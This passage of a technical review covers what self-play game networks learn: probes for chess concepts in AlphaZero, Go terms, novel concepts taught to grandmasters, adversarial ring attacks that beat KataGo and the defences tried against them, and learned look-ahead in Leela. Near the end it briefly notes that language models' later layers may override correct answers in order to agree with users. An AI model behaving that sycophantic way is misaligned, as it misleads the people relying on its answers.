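- The 32,000-step copy won all 100 games against the 16,000-step copy. Kramnik found that the weaker copy had only a crude grasp of material and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the stronger one valued material well.
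- The 64,000-step copy beat the 32,000-step copy in 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. The main difference Kramnik saw was king safety. The weaker copy underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.
- The 128,000-step copy had 52 wins and 8 losses against the 64,000-step copy. (With the 20 draws, the published figures add up to only 80 games.) It had a much deeper sense of which attacks would work. Sometimes it accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and went on to win. Kramnik saw less difference in slow positional play and in endgames.

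One expert's reading of games from a single training run agrees with the fitted weights that material comes first, followed by king safety and attack. This reading would be weak evidence by itself, but it doesn't rely on Stockfish's formulas or linear probes, so it would not share their errors.

AlphaZero learned openings next. Its policy head gave all opening moves roughly equal probability for the first 25,000 steps, but had adopted many of the standard ones by 60,000. The move 1.e4, which advances the king's pawn two squares, went from one option among many to an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training run. Black has 20 possible replies to it, and the combined probability of the four that became AlphaZero's favourites rose from 20%, the share expected by chance, to 80%. AlphaZero then refined its openings over hundreds of thousands of steps.

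McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero could recognise good openings only after it had learned about material and mobility. The order in which it learned them fits this idea but can't establish that one development caused the other. They also compare the sudden change in AlphaZero to one that other researchers had found in language models, which learn to pick up and continue patterns in a text over a short part of training.

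### A different path from human history

Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings during self-play and used them frequently. But it developed them differently than people did.

McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. AlphaZero started by choosing evenly among White's 20 legal first moves, which gives an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, its entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits on average across training runs, about the same as choosing evenly among seven moves.

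First moves in recorded human games became more varied over time. Between 1400 and 1800, players overwhelmingly opened with 1.e4, and the entropy of their first moves was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy in top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among three or four moves. AlphaZero's first moves became less varied during training, but after training it still spread its probability over more of them than top players did.

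The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner, while the surviving human games come mostly from fairly strong players. The human record also pools thousands of people with different tastes, while each AlphaZero run follows a single player as it develops. McGrath and colleagues consider these differences in the records a possible cause of the contrast, along with a real difference in how people and neural networks learn.

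### Where training runs agree and disagree

If the game itself determines what a self-taught network learns, separate training runs should reach the same result. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights (seeds). Averaged over three seeds, piece values converged on the usual ones, but preferences between good moves sometimes differed from run to run.

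The clearest case is the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which Black's two main replies on the third move are the Berlin defence (knight to f6) and pawn to a6. For years experts thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level, and many players now consider the two equally good. After a million training steps, the policy heads of two runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%. In two other runs, they gave it 5.5% and 7.7%, and gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%.

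Each run thus had a strong preference between moves that are probably about equally good. In the run McGrath and colleagues traced in detail, the preference formed quickly, after around 100,000 steps. A plausible reason is that self-play reinforces an early preference. When the policy head favours a move, the search visits it more, and the network gets more practice in the positions that follow. If the alternative is no better, game results put little pressure on the network to switch.

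For language models, this suggests that RL can leave an early preference in place when the alternatives earn about the same reward. Pretraining gives a language model many such preferences. However, the Berlin result is only about move probabilities. Two networks that prefer different moves could still evaluate positions by the same internal computation, and nobody has shown whether these two do. The preference also comes from the policy head alone, before any correction by search.

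### Terms from human Go commentary

Programmers had to define each chess concept exactly, but many Go terms are hard to put into a formula, such as *sente*, roughly the initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used people's written comments on games instead of formulas. They collected about 10,000 games from a teaching website where volunteers had commented on players' moves, and kept the 9,524 played on full-size boards. These games had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. Each probe had to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a particular Go term.

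Tomlin and colleagues studied two networks. They trained the first to imitate moves from 228,000 games, and it reached the level of a strong amateur. The second, ELF OpenGo, was self-taught and is an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors, reached a superhuman level and beat professional players.

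The table shows results for some of the 30 terms. Each result is the probability that a probe scores a random position whose comment contains the term higher than a random position whose comment does not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
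| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye | Empty space that a group surrounds | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Demand an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Many of these scores are low, partly because comments are an unreliable guide to the board. A reviewer may mention something that never happened in the game, or leave out something obvious. Some terms, such as "up", also have everyday meanings. Tomlin and colleagues used 60 ordinary words as a control, and the Go terms were significantly easier to predict. One exception was "opponents", which scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms, probably because it tends to appear in comments on particular kinds of position.

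They also wrote exact definitions for four patterns and probed for them. Average scores were much higher, at 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network. These patterns were easiest to detect in the early layers, while the terms from comments were easiest to predict in the later ones. The ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board, was the hardest of the four. It was harder to decode from the imitation network, which often played ladders badly, than from the self-play network.

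Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so learning from people and learning from self-play had apparently made almost the same terms easy to decode. Part of that agreement comes from the terms themselves. "Pincer" describes one recognisable pattern, while "up" can mean many things, so "pincer" should be easier to predict from any reasonable Go network. Tomlin and colleagues found that the terms were more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy, but they did not report the same test for ELF OpenGo.

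The self-play network's small advantage is also hard to interpret. The imitation network's input includes each group's liberties (the empty points next to its stones) and marks ko directly, while ELF OpenGo's input includes earlier positions instead. The two networks differ in design and are far apart in strength. Tomlin and colleagues therefore do not attribute the score differences to the training method.

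AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo show that RL can produce human-like concepts by itself, which limits what probes can reveal about language models. If researchers find a familiar human concept in a language model after a very large amount of RL, the concept could be left over from pretraining, or the model could have built a new version during RL that gives the same probe results.

### What probing can miss

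McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts tend to occur together, so a probe for one may partly detect another. They also took every position in their dataset from human games. AlphaZero trained on its own games, which often look different, so the probe scores may not describe how the network represents positions from those games.

Probing a large number of activations makes accidental correlations more likely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can pick up these spurious patterns, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by causal intervention. The controls in the chess study guard against probes that fit noise, but not against real correlations between concepts.

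The probes also don't show that the network uses the concepts they find. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a very small example, a network that adds three numbers. It computes three intermediate values: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of all three, and the third number alone. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, these values are 5, 9 and 4. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers, a natural step towards the answer, perfectly from the first value. But the network's output copies the second value, so changing the 5 would not affect it.

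Such unused information also arises in networks that learn from data. In the language experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), probes could decode even a property that varied at random, well above chance. For similar reasons, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, does not count probing alone as explaining a network's mechanisms.

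The evidence from AlphaZero goes somewhat further than probes alone, because the fitted piece values describe the value head's output and Kramnik's observations describe actual games. Together they make it hard to argue that the network only stores memorised positions. They still do not identify which internal computations produce the evaluations, and, as the imbalance term illustrates, a decodable concept may have no direct role in those computations.

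A more basic objection is that probing finds only the concepts people thought to look for. A high score shows that a human concept matches part of the network, but doesn't measure how much of the network remains unexplained. AlphaZero could represent every concept on the list and still rely mainly on others that no chess player has described. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* makes this criticism of studying a machine through human concepts, then looks for concepts that people lack.

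McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list of concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation takes a large table of activations and finds a small number of recurring patterns, called factors, that can be added together to approximate it. A researcher then has to work out what each factor responds to. Several factors matched ideas that chess players would recognise, but most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained.

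## What the networks know that experts do not, and what they miss

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to search AlphaZero's network for chess ideas beyond human knowledge without naming concepts in advance. The researchers tested whether four of the world's best players could learn the ideas they found, and published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Their results suggest that the network contains chess knowledge that experts lack. But Go programs that learned in much the same way lack something that amateurs pick up easily.

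### Searching for concepts without names

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector with one weight for each activation in a layer, much like a linear probe. They find the vector using contrasts from AlphaZero's search instead of labelled examples.

The researchers first looked for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess, so it should score about 61% against the weaker one. Such positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. From each position, the researchers ran MCTS, which returns the line of play it rates best along with others it rates worse. The network produces activations for every position on these lines. If z⁺ₜ stands for the activations after move t of the best line, and z⁻ₜ for those on a worse line, the problem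 is to

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

Here T is the length of the line, and v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the same measure of weight size as in the chess probes, makes v rely on few activations. (A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities trivially, so a useful solution needs some positive margin between the lines.)

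For instance, suppose a network has only three activations. After the first move, they are (1, 4, 0) on the best line and (1, 2, 3) on the worse one. After the second move, they are (3, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 2). Only the second activation is higher on the best line both times, so a vector with all its weight on that activation separates the two lines.

For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also added worse lines that branch off the best line a move or more later, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by chance.

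Many vectors found this way apply to only one position. To remove them, the researchers tested whether each vector could help teach a weaker version of the network. They first collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector separates the best line from a worse one. As the student, they used the latest checkpoint whose top move matched the full network's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to bring its move probabilities closer to the full network's, then measured how often the two networks chose the same move on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors.

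The surviving concepts were quick to teach. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the remaining prototypes as they would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. However, the students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. Prototypes may simply be better training material overall, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of teaching a single concept.

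The last filter compared each vector v with human games. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmaster games through the network, and found the basic directions that make up the activations in each set. They then tried to rebuild v from k of AlphaZero's directions, and separately from k of the human ones. A concept counted as novel only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had survived the teaching test. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 survived the teaching test and 17 or 18 survived both.

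A separate comparison supports the idea that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. The rank of a set of activations is the number of independent directions needed to build them all. Using 17,184 positions, Schut and colleagues found a rank of 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games at layer 19, the end of the network's main body. In the policy head, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw board positions don't explain the gap, because their rank was slightly higher for the human games, 730 against 728.

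A gap of about 5% is hard to interpret, though. AlphaZero trained only on its own games, so its activations may simply vary more on the kind of position it trained on. The novelty filter shows only that human games express a concept less well than AlphaZero's do, so a grandmaster may still understand it.

None of these steps shows that the network uses the vectors. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues therefore ran an amplification test, in which they strengthened a concept in the network's activations on puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of positions that experts labelled by theme. This affected which moves the network chose. A vector from this method can therefore steer play, which goes beyond what the probes of McGrath and colleagues could show. The suite's themes are human ones, so the result supports the method more directly than it supports any particular new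 concept.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

All four grandmasters in the study held or had held world championship titles. In the first phase, each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, which gave lines of moves without explanation. In the third, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase.

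| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Published gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

Together, the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The published gain for the fourth player seems to be based on 16 puzzles in both phases; with 15 in the last phase, it would be 9 points. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

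Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using tactics to exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to make the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, then retreated it to e3 after a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6. The resulting position is the same as after the natural move, except that Black has a pawn on h6. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, even though it looks like a free move for Black. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a large loss by the usual piece values, and continue developing. White then stands better because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost if it weren't there.

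In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, and improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess, but the player was surprised to see them combined in positions where someone following human principles would play differently. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common, so this concept still has no clear definition in human terms.

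The study is weak evidence about how much the players learned. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice the larger standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

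A bigger problem is that the study had no control group, such as players who studied solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before taking the same final test. The gains might therefore have come from practice, or from a general lesson that the answer is probably a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues consider the second explanation but think it less likely for players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

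The scoring is also open to doubt because it measures agreement with AlphaZero rather than the strength of a move. Separate training runs of AlphaZero can settle on different moves of about equal value, as they did in the Ruy Lopez, so a player could lose points for a good alternative or gain them by learning which moves one program tends to play. The queen sacrifice is more convincing than the totals in this respect, because Schut and colleagues can identify the pawn that decides whether it works.

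### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

A network can find plans like these and still miss basics of its game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a basic weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, but with some additions, such as an input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

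Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, so KataGo couldn't adapt. It learned only from its own moves. Its search took KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy head instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. Training began against early, weak KataGo checkpoints and moved on to stronger ones with more search.

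An early adversary learned to make KataGo pass too soon when it played without search, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple restriction on passing stopped this attack. Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the restricted version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary found a deeper weakness that did not depend on the restriction. The table shows its results against the ordinary KataGo. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search.

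| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary, by contrast, loses to human amateurs.

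An adversary can beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones, whatever its shape, by filling all its liberties (the empty points next to it). For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the ring is captured. More search helps only if it finds the capture early enough for KataGo to escape.

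One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot a handicap of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have used the same attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

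Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels (sets of activations that cover the board) differed sharply at layer 26. Later training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way. Those channels are a likely source of the error, but the comparison does not prove that they cause it.

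KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network's small filters learn a local way to judge whether a group is alive. For example, each stone might pass its neighbours a running count of the liberties on its side. These counts can add up correctly in a branching group, but in a ring they can travel all the way round and include the same liberties again, making a group in danger look safe. Large rings are rare in ordinary play, so a method that fails on them would still work nearly all the time.

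Ladders, which teachers show to beginners, are another gap. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them, even though Tomlin and colleagues found that a probe could detect ladders in the same self-play network. Recognising a ladder is evidently easier than working out where it ends, which can depend on a stone on the far side of the board.

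### How the defences fared

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon became almost harmless, winning none of 50 games against a May 2023 network with 32 visits. But after the adversary was trained further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

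In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutions with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer learned only from games against itself and won two of three games against professionals. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each defence. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, the non-profit FAR.AI's account of the same research.

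| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used rings. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 network, getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, with only 6% as much training as KataGo.

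The defences did make KataGo harder to attack. After the arms race, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary that won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. KataGo also reliably learned to beat the particular adversaries it trained against, but it didn't learn the general idea. The rings in successive attacks differed in size, location and the stones inside them, and people find all of them about equally easy to handle. KataGo had to learn each variation more or less separately, even with many examples in which the ring decided the game.

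The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that convolutions are the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining candidate, because a program that always faces a copy of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits their shared mistakes. This is plausible, but networks that learned from people have similar trouble. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two Go networks on a million games to imitate strong human players, then tested both on positions from 24 of the cyclic adversary's games. The conventional network's attack probability, their measure of vulnerability, was 70%. The other network, which mixed convolutions with transformer blocks, had an attack probability of 24%. It also scored 80% at recognising ladders, compared with 59% for the conventional network.

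The network's design therefore still seems to matter, although Ju's test used a fixed set of attacks rather than an adversary trained against the new network. Self-play also seems unnecessary for the weakness to arise. Strong players, human or program, rarely make large, vulnerable rings, so a network trained on either kind of game has few examples to learn from.

### Chess concepts on a shuffled board

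*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether a network still represents familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions. It used Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Memorised openings are useless in Chess960, but the rules are otherwise almost the same and ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. The researchers trained probes on standard chess positions from the Strategic Test Suite and tested them on both standard and Chess960 positions.

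The network was a transformer with 270 million weights that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. According to Ju and colleagues, it learned by supervised training on games that Stockfish had annotated, unlike AlphaZero, which learned by RL. Its targets were therefore Stockfish's evaluations. The table shows the accuracy of the best of three probing methods, which searches for a sparse vector much as Schut and colleagues did.

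| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Accuracy fell for every concept. Lomasov and colleagues summarise the drop as 10–20%, but their results show declines of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across all three methods. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. This fits the drop in its playing strength from grandmaster level to nearer amateur level in Chess960.

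The probes could partly explain the drop in accuracy, however. They may have relied on correlations that hold only in standard chess, such as the usual placement of the other pieces, while the network still represents the concept in another direction. Training new probes on Chess960 positions didn't restore the accuracy, but 240 examples are few for fitting a probe.

Lomasov and colleagues also found that accuracy fell from about 80–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15, and described the later layers as increasingly alien. A simpler explanation is that these layers mainly select moves. McGrath and colleagues considered the same explanation for AlphaZero's later blocks. Chess networks also sometimes find the right move in their middle layers and then lose it in later ones.

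This network learned from Stockfish, so the study can't show whether concepts learned through self-play are equally fragile. The high probe scores for AlphaZero don't rule that out, because McGrath and colleagues tested only positions from standard human games.

### What "rich structure" can mean

A network trained by self-play can find plans that surprise world champions and still miss a danger that amateurs can see, partly because the training loss is an average over the positions that come up in training. In AlphaZero's loss, a value head that predicts a certain win (+1) in a lost position (−1) has an error of (−1 − 1)² = 4, the largest possible. If such positions make up one in 10,000, they add only 0.0004 to the average. A tiny improvement in the evaluation of ordinary positions can lower the loss more than fixing these errors would. Training can therefore improve a network's evaluation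 of common positions well beyond human level while leaving a basic error in rare ones.

A person who learns how capture works in Go can apply the rule to a ring-shaped group of stones, because the rule is the same for every shape. KataGo's search can apply the same rule, but its network has to estimate the outcome from patterns. The estimate matches the rule for nearly all the groups in KataGo's own games, so a probe for whether a group is safe would probably score well on those games. The difference between the network's calculation and the rule shows up only in unusual positions.

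When researchers find rich structure in a self-taught network, they have shown it only for the positions they tested. In positions like those from training, the networks make many useful distinctions, including some that are new to experts. In less familiar positions, they may fail to make even a distinction as basic as whether a group in Go is alive, and playing strength is a poor guide to where they will fail.

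This complicates the test for replacement in language models. Suppose RL builds a new mechanism for algebra, and a model still solves its usual problems after researchers disable the old mechanism from pretraining. The new mechanism could still fail on rare problems that the old one handled, so it would have replaced the old one only in part. Ordinary benchmarks might miss these failures, just as ordinary games did not reveal KataGo's problem with rings. A convincing test would have to include a deliberate search for problems that make the new mechanism fail.

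## Planning computed inside the network

A network that represents king safety or a threat to the queen may still choose its moves by matching positions to familiar patterns. To plan, it must also work out what could follow from an action and use that to choose. AlphaZero's search does this outside the network. Results from the probe for mate threats hinted that the network itself also does a little of this. Researchers have since found much stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero's network and in agents that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

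### Three tests for look-ahead in Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy network without any search. This version of Leela is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each token. It learned to predict the results of searches that an earlier Leela model had run, so its training targets were much like those of AlphaZero's network, although it did not generate its own training games.

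Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers started from 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave every move by the winning side a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave none of those moves more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates on the third move (counting each player's turn as one move) by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about a rook on h4 should affect the probability it gives to the knight move.

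Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. They changed each position slightly, for example by moving one piece, so that the winning move no longer worked but the smaller network's choice hardly changed. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the changed position. If the winning move became much less likely, that square had held information Leela needed. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

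Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's target and the square the researchers had changed, the most influential other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The choice of the knight move therefore depends heavily on a square that no piece will reach until two moves later.

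The next test was on the transformer's attention heads, which move information between squares. For each square, a head computes 64 weights that set how much information that square takes from each square on the board, which makes 4,096 links per head. In one head in layer 12, the link from the third move's target to the first move's target was often the strongest. Setting this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. The direction of the link makes sense for look-ahead. The policy head scores a move from the activations at its start and target squares, so what the network has computed about h4 has to reach g6 to influence the knight move.

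Other heads mostly link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues cut the links leading out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. For a rook on its way to h4, this blocks information about what the rook would attack from h4. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while cutting links in the heads for other pieces, or from a random square, made little difference. This may be the study's most informative result, because the network seems to be computing the effects a piece would have from a square it hasn't reached yet.

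Finally, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the first move's target square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The patching and link-removal results show that the network also uses information stored on the third move's target square.

These findings apply to a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the other 17%, the effects were generally weaker, and the special link in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of its attention head. The target square of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect, which is odd for a network that follows a line of play. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious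 in these puzzles to need much computation.

### Longer lines and competing moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles. Patching the fifth move's target usually had a noticeable effect, and a probe predicted the seventh move's target somewhat better than a probe on a random network did. The same head in layer 12 carried information back from both the third and fifth moves. It responded most to one pattern, in which a piece lands on a square, the opponent captures it there, and the next move goes elsewhere. The pattern had a similar effect whether it began on the first move or the third.

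Cruz also looked at positions where Leela gave two winning moves about equal probability. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore seems to compare at least two continuations, a possibility that Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features and identified the 100 that most affected each of the two likeliest moves. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, so competing moves depend on largely different features.

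One of their examples shows how such a calculation can be outweighed. White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Switching off a feature that detects the player's own pawn on that square had nearly the same effect. The network already had enough information to favour the mate, but features related to defence apparently lowered the move's probability.

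### Correct moves that later layers override

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that this happens often in the same Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied. The policy head normally uses only the last layer's output. The researchers used the logit lens to get move probabilities for every layer, setting the contributions of all later layers to zero.

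The resulting policies get stronger with depth, but unevenly. In a tournament between them, the policy from layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993, the policy from layer 11 had 1,117, and the full network had 2,268. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed across the layers from a queen move to a capture, then to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

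In other puzzles, a middle layer favours the winning move but the final layer does not. Sandmann and colleagues used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave each of the winning side's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

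A middle layer could find the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important. In 61.6% of these puzzles, removing the single link in layer 12 had a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network was evidently still looking ahead, but its final output didn't follow the result.

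Most forgotten solutions are sacrifices (87.3%), and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. To test whether it was favouring safety, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's policy would change a concept such as king safety:

Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s′) − c(s)]

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. The values of c come from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. If a layer gives 70% to a move that adds 10 points of king safety and 30% to one that subtracts 20 points, the result is 7 − 6 = +1. Early and middle layers tended to favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put more weight on moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

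The researchers then shifted the layer 13 activations in the direction that made the network less responsive to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This supports the explanation that a learned preference for safe play overrides the look-ahead, but it doesn't isolate that cause. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so there was no correct answer to recover. Puzzles tend to reward attacking moves, so a more aggressive network should do better on them anyway.

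Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training might have taught the network to avoid these moves. They ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The training target would therefore have favoured the correct move if such positions had come up. A general caution about giving up material works in most games but fails in rare positions, as does KataGo's way of judging groups.

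For language models, this makes it harder to tell whether RL reuses a pretrained mechanism or replaces it. RL could leave the mechanism intact while later layers override its result. If researchers then disabled the mechanism, the model's answers might hardly change. That would look like replacement, even though the old mechanism had still worked and no new one had replaced it. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of language models in which middle layers contain a correct answer that later layers override, for example because the model tends to agree with the user. A test for replacement should therefore examine the middle layers as well as the final answer.

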